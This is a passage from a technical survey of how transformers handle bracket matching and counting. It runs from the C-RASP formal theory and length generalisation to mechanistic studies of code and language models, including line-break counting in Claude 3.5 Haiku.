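Stacks and counters come from the theory of machines that read one symbol at a time. Hypotheses can also come from programs written with operations a transformer can perform. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a language for such programs, in 2021. A RASP program selects which positions each position attends to, averages the values there, and computes functions of the results at each position separately.

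RASP is more permissive than real transformers. In RASP, attention can depend on any comparison between two positions, and a program can apply any computable function at a single position. A RASP program for a task therefore doesn't guarantee that a real transformer can do it.

In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) designed a stricter version, C-RASP, in which attention can only count. Each line of a program assigns either a whole number or a true-or-false value to every position. The program can check which symbol is at a position, combine conditions, count the positions so far that meet a condition, and add, subtract or compare counts. They proved that a transformer with ordinary softmax attention can run any C-RASP program exactly, on strings of any length.

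Their program for Dyck-1 has only a few lines. Here it is in slightly condensed form, with the values it computes for `())(`:

| Name | Definition | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | number of `(` so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | number of `)` so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| violation | closes > opens | false | false | true | false |
| violations | number of positions so far with a violation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
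| accept | violations = 0 and opens = closes | false | true | false | false |

The last value in the last row is the answer for the whole string. The count of violations depends on two other counts, so a transformer needs two rounds of averaging to run the program.

C-RASP ranks tasks differently from the theory of machines. Dyck-1 has a C-RASP program, but parity, which a two-state machine can recognise, does not. This matches the successes and failures of the transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained.

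### From short programs to longer strings

Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have short programs in a restricted form of RASP. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of one direction of this conjecture for an idealised learner.

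For each length n, this learner chooses the simplest transformer that is right on every string of up to n/2 symbols. Simplicity depends on the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and how much the attention depends on the distance between positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, every transformer the learner chooses is also right on all strings of up to n symbols.

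Only finitely many algorithms are simple enough for the learner to consider. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string. Once the training data include that string, the learner can no longer choose that algorithm, so eventually only correct ones remain.

The proof also covers programs that use position in limited ways, such as checking whether a position is odd or looking at the previous symbol. These programs need position encodings, but a mask and a start symbol are enough for programs that don't use position in these ways.

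Huang and colleagues use a communication argument to show that some tasks have no C-RASP program. Suppose two people each hold half of a string of 2N symbols. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the first person needs to send the second only about log N bits, essentially a few counts. Huang and colleagues apply this argument to copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers. It also rules out a program for Dyck-2, because the second person may need to know the type of all N brackets in the first half.

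Dyck-(k, m) does have a program, which can keep the same counts as the uniform-attention network of Wen and colleagues. So with several bracket types, the theory guarantees generalisation to longer strings only if the nesting depth is limited. This fits the results of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose transformers became much less accurate on longer Dyck-2 strings with no depth limit. But the theorem does not rule out generalisation when no program exists.

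Huang and colleagues tested the theory on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 finite-state languages. They trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and measured generalisation on strings of 101 to 150. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalised on the 13 and failed on the four. The team had searched for training settings that worked on strings of up to 100 symbols, so the results show what transformers can learn under favourable settings rather than what a typical training run produces.

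In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), transformers trained on strings of up to 200 symbols stayed accurate up to 500 symbols on finite-state languages that have C-RASP programs, but became less accurate with length on finite-state languages that don't. The results average the five best runs for each language among those with perfect accuracy at the training lengths. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes an extension of C-RASP, called C\*-RASP, with a similar guarantee for an idealised learner.

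The guarantee does not specify how long the training strings must be. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) notes that no general method can compute this length for every C-RASP program. It also points out that parity has no program, but a restricted version called PARITY_k has one for every k, so the theory predicts eventual success however large k is. Limiting the number of 1s, for example, would make a program possible, because it could check the count against each even number up to the limit. With a limit of 1,000, success might require training strings far longer than anyone would use. The paper derives computable bounds to separate such cases from those in which transformers should generalise within a reasonable time.

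### Recovering programs from trained transformers

A transformer that generalises as C-RASP predicts might still use some other method. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to extract the programs from trained networks.

The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a dialect of RASP that uses softmax attention. The translation is exact if a fixed linear function can replace each layer normalisation. Every path through the network gets its own variables, so the program can be very long. The program for a four-layer network that finds the most common symbol in a string had more than 16 million lines.

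The method then removes every part whose removal hardly changes the network's output, and replaces the remaining matrices and functions with simple named operations where it can. In this example, that left a three-line program. The researchers count an extraction as successful if the program matches every one of the network's predictions on at least 90% of strings.

They applied this to Dyck-1 with limited depth. The networks had learned next-symbol-set prediction from strings of up to 50 symbols:

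| Language | Strings of 101–150 symbols with no errors | Lines in the extracted program |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(1, 2) | 100% | 9 |
| Dyck-(1, 3) | 100% | extraction failed |
| Dyck-(1, 4) | 98.3% | 4 |
| Dyck-(1, 12) | 97.4% | 14 |

The program for Dyck-(1, 4) averages evenly over the string to find the shares of start symbols, opening brackets and closing brackets. A function of these three shares then determines what may come next:

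- An opening bracket is legal if opens − closes < 4 × starts.
- A closing bracket is legal if opens > closes.
- The string may end if opens = closes.

After the start symbol and `(()`, for example, the start symbol's share is 0.25, that of opening brackets is 0.5 and that of closing brackets is 0.25. The start symbol appears only once, so dividing the difference between the opening and closing shares by its share gives the depth, here 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. This helps explain why these networks succeeded on Dyck-(1, 2), where Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks without a start symbol had failed.

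The programs for Dyck-(1, 2) and Dyck-(1, 12) are less tidy because they give opening and closing brackets different weights and compensate for the imbalance in later steps. In the Dyck-(1, 12) program, one function also corrects another's errors. Both programs track the balance of brackets closely enough for strings of up to 150 symbols, although neither is a textbook counter.

The best networks generalised on 14 of the 17 finite-state languages, and extraction succeeded for nine of those 14. Extraction failed for all three languages on which the networks did not generalise. The best networks generalised on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and extraction succeeded for exactly those eight.

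A network may have a simple algorithm even when attempts to extract a program from it fail. In all five cases where a network generalised but extraction failed, layer normalisation did something no linear function could replace. Several hand-built solutions for bracket matching also depend on layer normalisation in this way.

The result for one of the five languages also conflicts with the earlier results. This language contains the strings of 0s, 1s and 2s in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. It has no C-RASP program, and transformers failed to generalise on it in the 2024 experiments. In 2026, a one-layer transformer made no mistakes on strings of up to 150 symbols. If long runs of 2s were rare in the test strings, attending to the last few symbols would have been enough to produce this result.

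The extracted programs describe behaviour on long strings but do not predict it, because the researchers used strings of up to 150 symbols to decide which parts of each network to remove. They also tried extraction using only strings of the training lengths, on six networks that were nearly perfect at those lengths but failed on longer strings, and obtained programs for three. These programs reproduced the networks' answers on short strings but not their mistakes on long ones, where layer normalisation played a larger role.

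## Brackets and counting in language models trained on text and code

Most of the networks described so far were trained only on brackets, counts or other artificial sequences. A language model trained on code also has to close brackets, but it does so with heads and neurons that serve many other purposes. The mechanisms found in small networks reappear in such models, though usually in a rougher form and alongside other mechanisms.

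### Averaging in a model of Python code

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections to trace. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. One of their 20 test tasks was to close a list with `]` if it was flat and with `]]` if it was nested. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average value.

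The circuit they found for closing lists works in three steps:

1. The embedding of `[` activates a channel that acts as a detector for opening brackets.
2. A head in the third layer has queries close to zero, so it attends evenly to all the tokens so far. It averages the detector's values and writes the result to a single channel.
3. A head in the fifth layer uses this average as its query and turns it into a yes or no. If the average is high enough, the head produces a signal for `]]`.

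The last step relies on an attention sink, an extra term in the softmax that absorbs attention without adding anything to the output. If one token scores x and the sink scores s, the token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(s − x)). This weight is 95% when x is 3 above s and 5% when x is 3 below it, so the head switches on quite sharply.

This is a simplified form of depth averaging. As described, the circuit does not subtract closing brackets, so it measures the share of opening brackets rather than depth. It also compares that share with a fixed threshold, whereas the hand-built Dyck networks use a start symbol to correct for length.

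Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict two kinds of mistake. An unmatched `[` in a comment before a flat list should make the model close the list with `]]`, and it did. A plain counter that included brackets in comments would make the same mistake, so this result does not favour averaging. The second prediction, which is more specific to averaging, is that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a flat list of 10 tokens. The model made this mistake even with none of its parts removed, and so did ordinary dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore use averaging too, but nobody traced their circuits.

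The other evidence for the circuit is less clear. Deleting the small circuits from otherwise intact models severely damaged performance on the tasks. But to describe the bracket circuit so briefly, the researchers also removed 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that seemed redundant, and rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. They acknowledge that their circuits do not pass full causal scrubbing, which would replace the frozen averages with values from random inputs. The blog post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the extracted circuits do not reflect the models' real computations. This objection applies less to the dilution of long lists because it occurred in the complete model.

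*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests the coding model again and adds that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. A weight that helps close lists may therefore have other roles.

### Reliable and unreliable heads in the same model

Ordinary language models can make bracket mistakes even when some of their parts have the right answer. Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, gave seven models prompts such as `print(str(str(454`, preceded by a comment that named the number to print. The tokenizers represent one to four closing parentheses as single tokens, so each model had to choose among `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))`. All seven were at least 99% accurate when the answer was one or two parentheses. Beyond that, they varied widely:

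| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 100% | 83% |

Rai and colleagues converted the output of each attention head and feed-forward neuron directly into scores for the four tokens to find which parts of a model favoured the right one. They called a component "sound" if it ranked the right token highest in at least 70% of cases for more than one of the four answers.

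Few components met this standard. In CodeLlama, 27 of the 1,024 heads were accurate for only one answer, six for two answers and one for all four. Accuracy on a single answer does not require counting, since a head that always promotes `)))` would be right whenever the answer is three and wrong otherwise. Some neurons could not separate neighbouring answers. One CodeLlama neuron promoted `)` when its activation was negative and both `)))` and `))))` when it was positive.

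The CodeLlama head that was accurate for all four answers was right almost every time, while the full model averaged 96%. The head attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open, in this case `print`. This resembles attention lookup, but the head finds the outermost open call instead of the top of the stack. This attention pattern doesn't explain the counting, because the mask hides later tokens from `print`, so its vector is the same whether one parenthesis is open or four. The number must somehow come from how the head divides its attention between `print` and the other tokens.

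Rai and colleagues then ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the outputs of the best ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to about 100%, and strengthening ten did the same for four parentheses. With up to 60 heads strengthened, every model reached about 100% on every answer, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. A general bias towards longer tokens cannot explain the gain, because the researchers strengthened the same heads for every answer and accuracy on one and two parentheses did not fall. Strengthening neurons alone had little effect, especially in the smaller models.

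A collection of heuristics describes these models best, and attention lookup is one of the better ones. In Pythia, strengthening either of two non-overlapping sets of four attention heads could raise accuracy to about 100%, which is hard to explain with a single counter or stack. However, every prompt followed the same template, and Rai and colleagues warn that synthetic data may exaggerate the benefit. On HumanEval, a standard test of writing short programs, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama 2's score from 11.6% to 17.1% but left CodeLlama's and Pythia's almost unchanged.

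### Finding the open bracket in larger models

To close brackets of several types correctly, a language model must track which type is on top of the stack. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied this in Pythia-1B, which was trained on general text and source code. They chose Dyck strings with up to four bracket types because they wanted a task with a known algorithm for comparing two theories of how networks learn.

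The model predicted the right closing bracket about 60% of the time. This figure understates its ability, because an opening bracket was usually legal as well, and 77% of the errors were opening brackets. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the right one first in 86% of cases.

By removing and restoring components, they assigned 26 heads and feed-forward layers to five stages: encoding the current token, updating the stack, reading the required bracket type, converting it to a closing bracket and shaping the final prediction. They also fitted 24 directions to the stack's contents. In this fit, each of the bottom six places in the stack has its own code for whether it is occupied and by which bracket type, much like the slots in the LSTM of Hewitt and colleagues. Removing these directions from the outputs of eight early components lowered accuracy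 from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, although random directions probably carry far less of the signal.

Later heads retrieve the bracket type. One head in the 15th layer gave its highest weight to the matching opening bracket in 17.6% of cases. This fell to 15.3% using only the part of its attention score that ignores position, and to 0.04% using only the positional part. Replacing the key at the matching bracket with the key of a different bracket type, taken from the same position in another string, reduced attention there from 0.183 to 0.063. The head therefore attends by content, but the replacement bracket may also have been at a different depth, so it is unclear whether the head matches depth, type or both.

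These results best fit attention lookup helped by a stack-like encoding. The attention is much less concentrated than in the small Dyck transformers, whose second layers put at least 98% of it on the top of the stack. As in Rai and colleagues' models, some components also make the right answer less likely. In each of the last three feed-forward layers, part of the output distinguishes one closing bracket from another, and removing that part from any one layer raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 points.

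The circuit also matters less on brackets in natural contexts. Removing the stack directions lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2% on 177 such brackets, and from 60.1% to 20.9% on a matching set of synthetic strings. The model presumably uses other cues in real text, or represents the stack there in directions that the synthetic strings did not reveal.

*SMELT* (2026) gives a further sign of lookup in language models that pass their input through the same block of layers twice. In a 1.6-billion-parameter version, the head that mattered most for completing Dyck strings attended mostly to the start token and nearby positions on the first pass. On the second pass, it almost stopped attending to the start token, as one would expect if the head finds its target only after the first pass has prepared the information.

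Whether a single head handles bracket matching may depend on a model's size. *SMolLM* (2026) trains very small models to write molecules as strings of characters, which must follow several rules, including bracket matching. In the larger model, removing one head on the first of eight passes raised bracket errors by 23 points and left errors in chemical rings and valences unchanged. In the smaller one, no head had a comparable effect, and the most important head differed between training runs. These ablations show where bracket matching happens, but not whether the head averages or looks up a partner.

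Probes on ordinary code provide even less evidence about the mechanism. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reads bracket depth from Pythia-160M on real Python functions. The probe is already 85.9% accurate at the input layer, largely because most tokens in real code are only shallowly nested. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) finds two subcomponents of an attention layer that seem to respond whenever a bracket is unclosed, which is a much coarser signal than depth.

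### Counting characters to the end of a line

Text with a fixed line width requires counting over a larger range. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production language model, predicts line breaks. The model reads tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the current line contains. It also has to infer the line width from earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. In their main example, the current line has 42 characters, the limit is 50, and the next word, "aluminum", does not fit.

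A linear probe can predict the character count from the activations after an early layer with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of the variation. The probe's accuracy alone might have suggested a single counter dimension like those in LSTMs.

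The curve makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. As with the depths in Yao and colleagues' lookup, the queries and keys can be points on a circle but not plain numbers. If the count i is at angle a·i and the line width k is at angle a·k, the score is cos(a(i − k)), which peaks when the two are equal. Rotating one set of points moves the peak, so a head can respond most strongly when, for example, five characters remain.

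The extra dimensions improve precision, since a single dimension would need either tiny steps or very large values to separate 150 counts. At 2 degrees per character, 150 characters fit on one circle, but the cosine between neighbouring counts differs from 1 by only 0.0006. A circle with 20 degrees per character raises the difference to 0.06 but repeats every 18 characters. Using both circles separates neighbouring counts without giving distant counts the same position. Claude's curve is less regular than this, but its ripples serve the same purpose.

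Several heads compare the count with the line width in this way, each with a different offset. Their combined output can distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone could not do. The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary separates words that fit from words that do not.

Heads in the first two layers make a new estimate of the character count at every token, and no unit goes up by one for each character. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over more recent ones, so the share left on the line break roughly indicates how many tokens have passed. The head converts this to characters at about four per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93,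 and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

Interventions confirmed that the model uses the count. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Within those dimensions, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

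Gurnee and colleagues also used the mechanism to find a way to disrupt the model's prediction of line breaks. Some counting heads attend to the characters `@@` as well as to line breaks, because `@@` marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting `@@` into the example, without changing the line's length, drew the heads' attention away and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

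Averaging best describes how the count arises, although these heads average over a limited window and combine several rough estimates. Attention lookup describes how the model later compares the count with the line width. The model computes a real count that controls its behaviour, but it does not carry the value from one step to the next as an LSTM counter cell does.

The curve may also have a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits an ideal helix to a language model's character counts on the same task. The R² is 0.69 for counts from 20 to 150 but 0.18 for 20 to 300. Fine-tuning the model to place the counts on such a helix left a line-breaking error of 7.3 characters, compared with 8.4 when the target was an evenly spaced line. Fine-tuning on the task itself reduced the error further, to 4.6.
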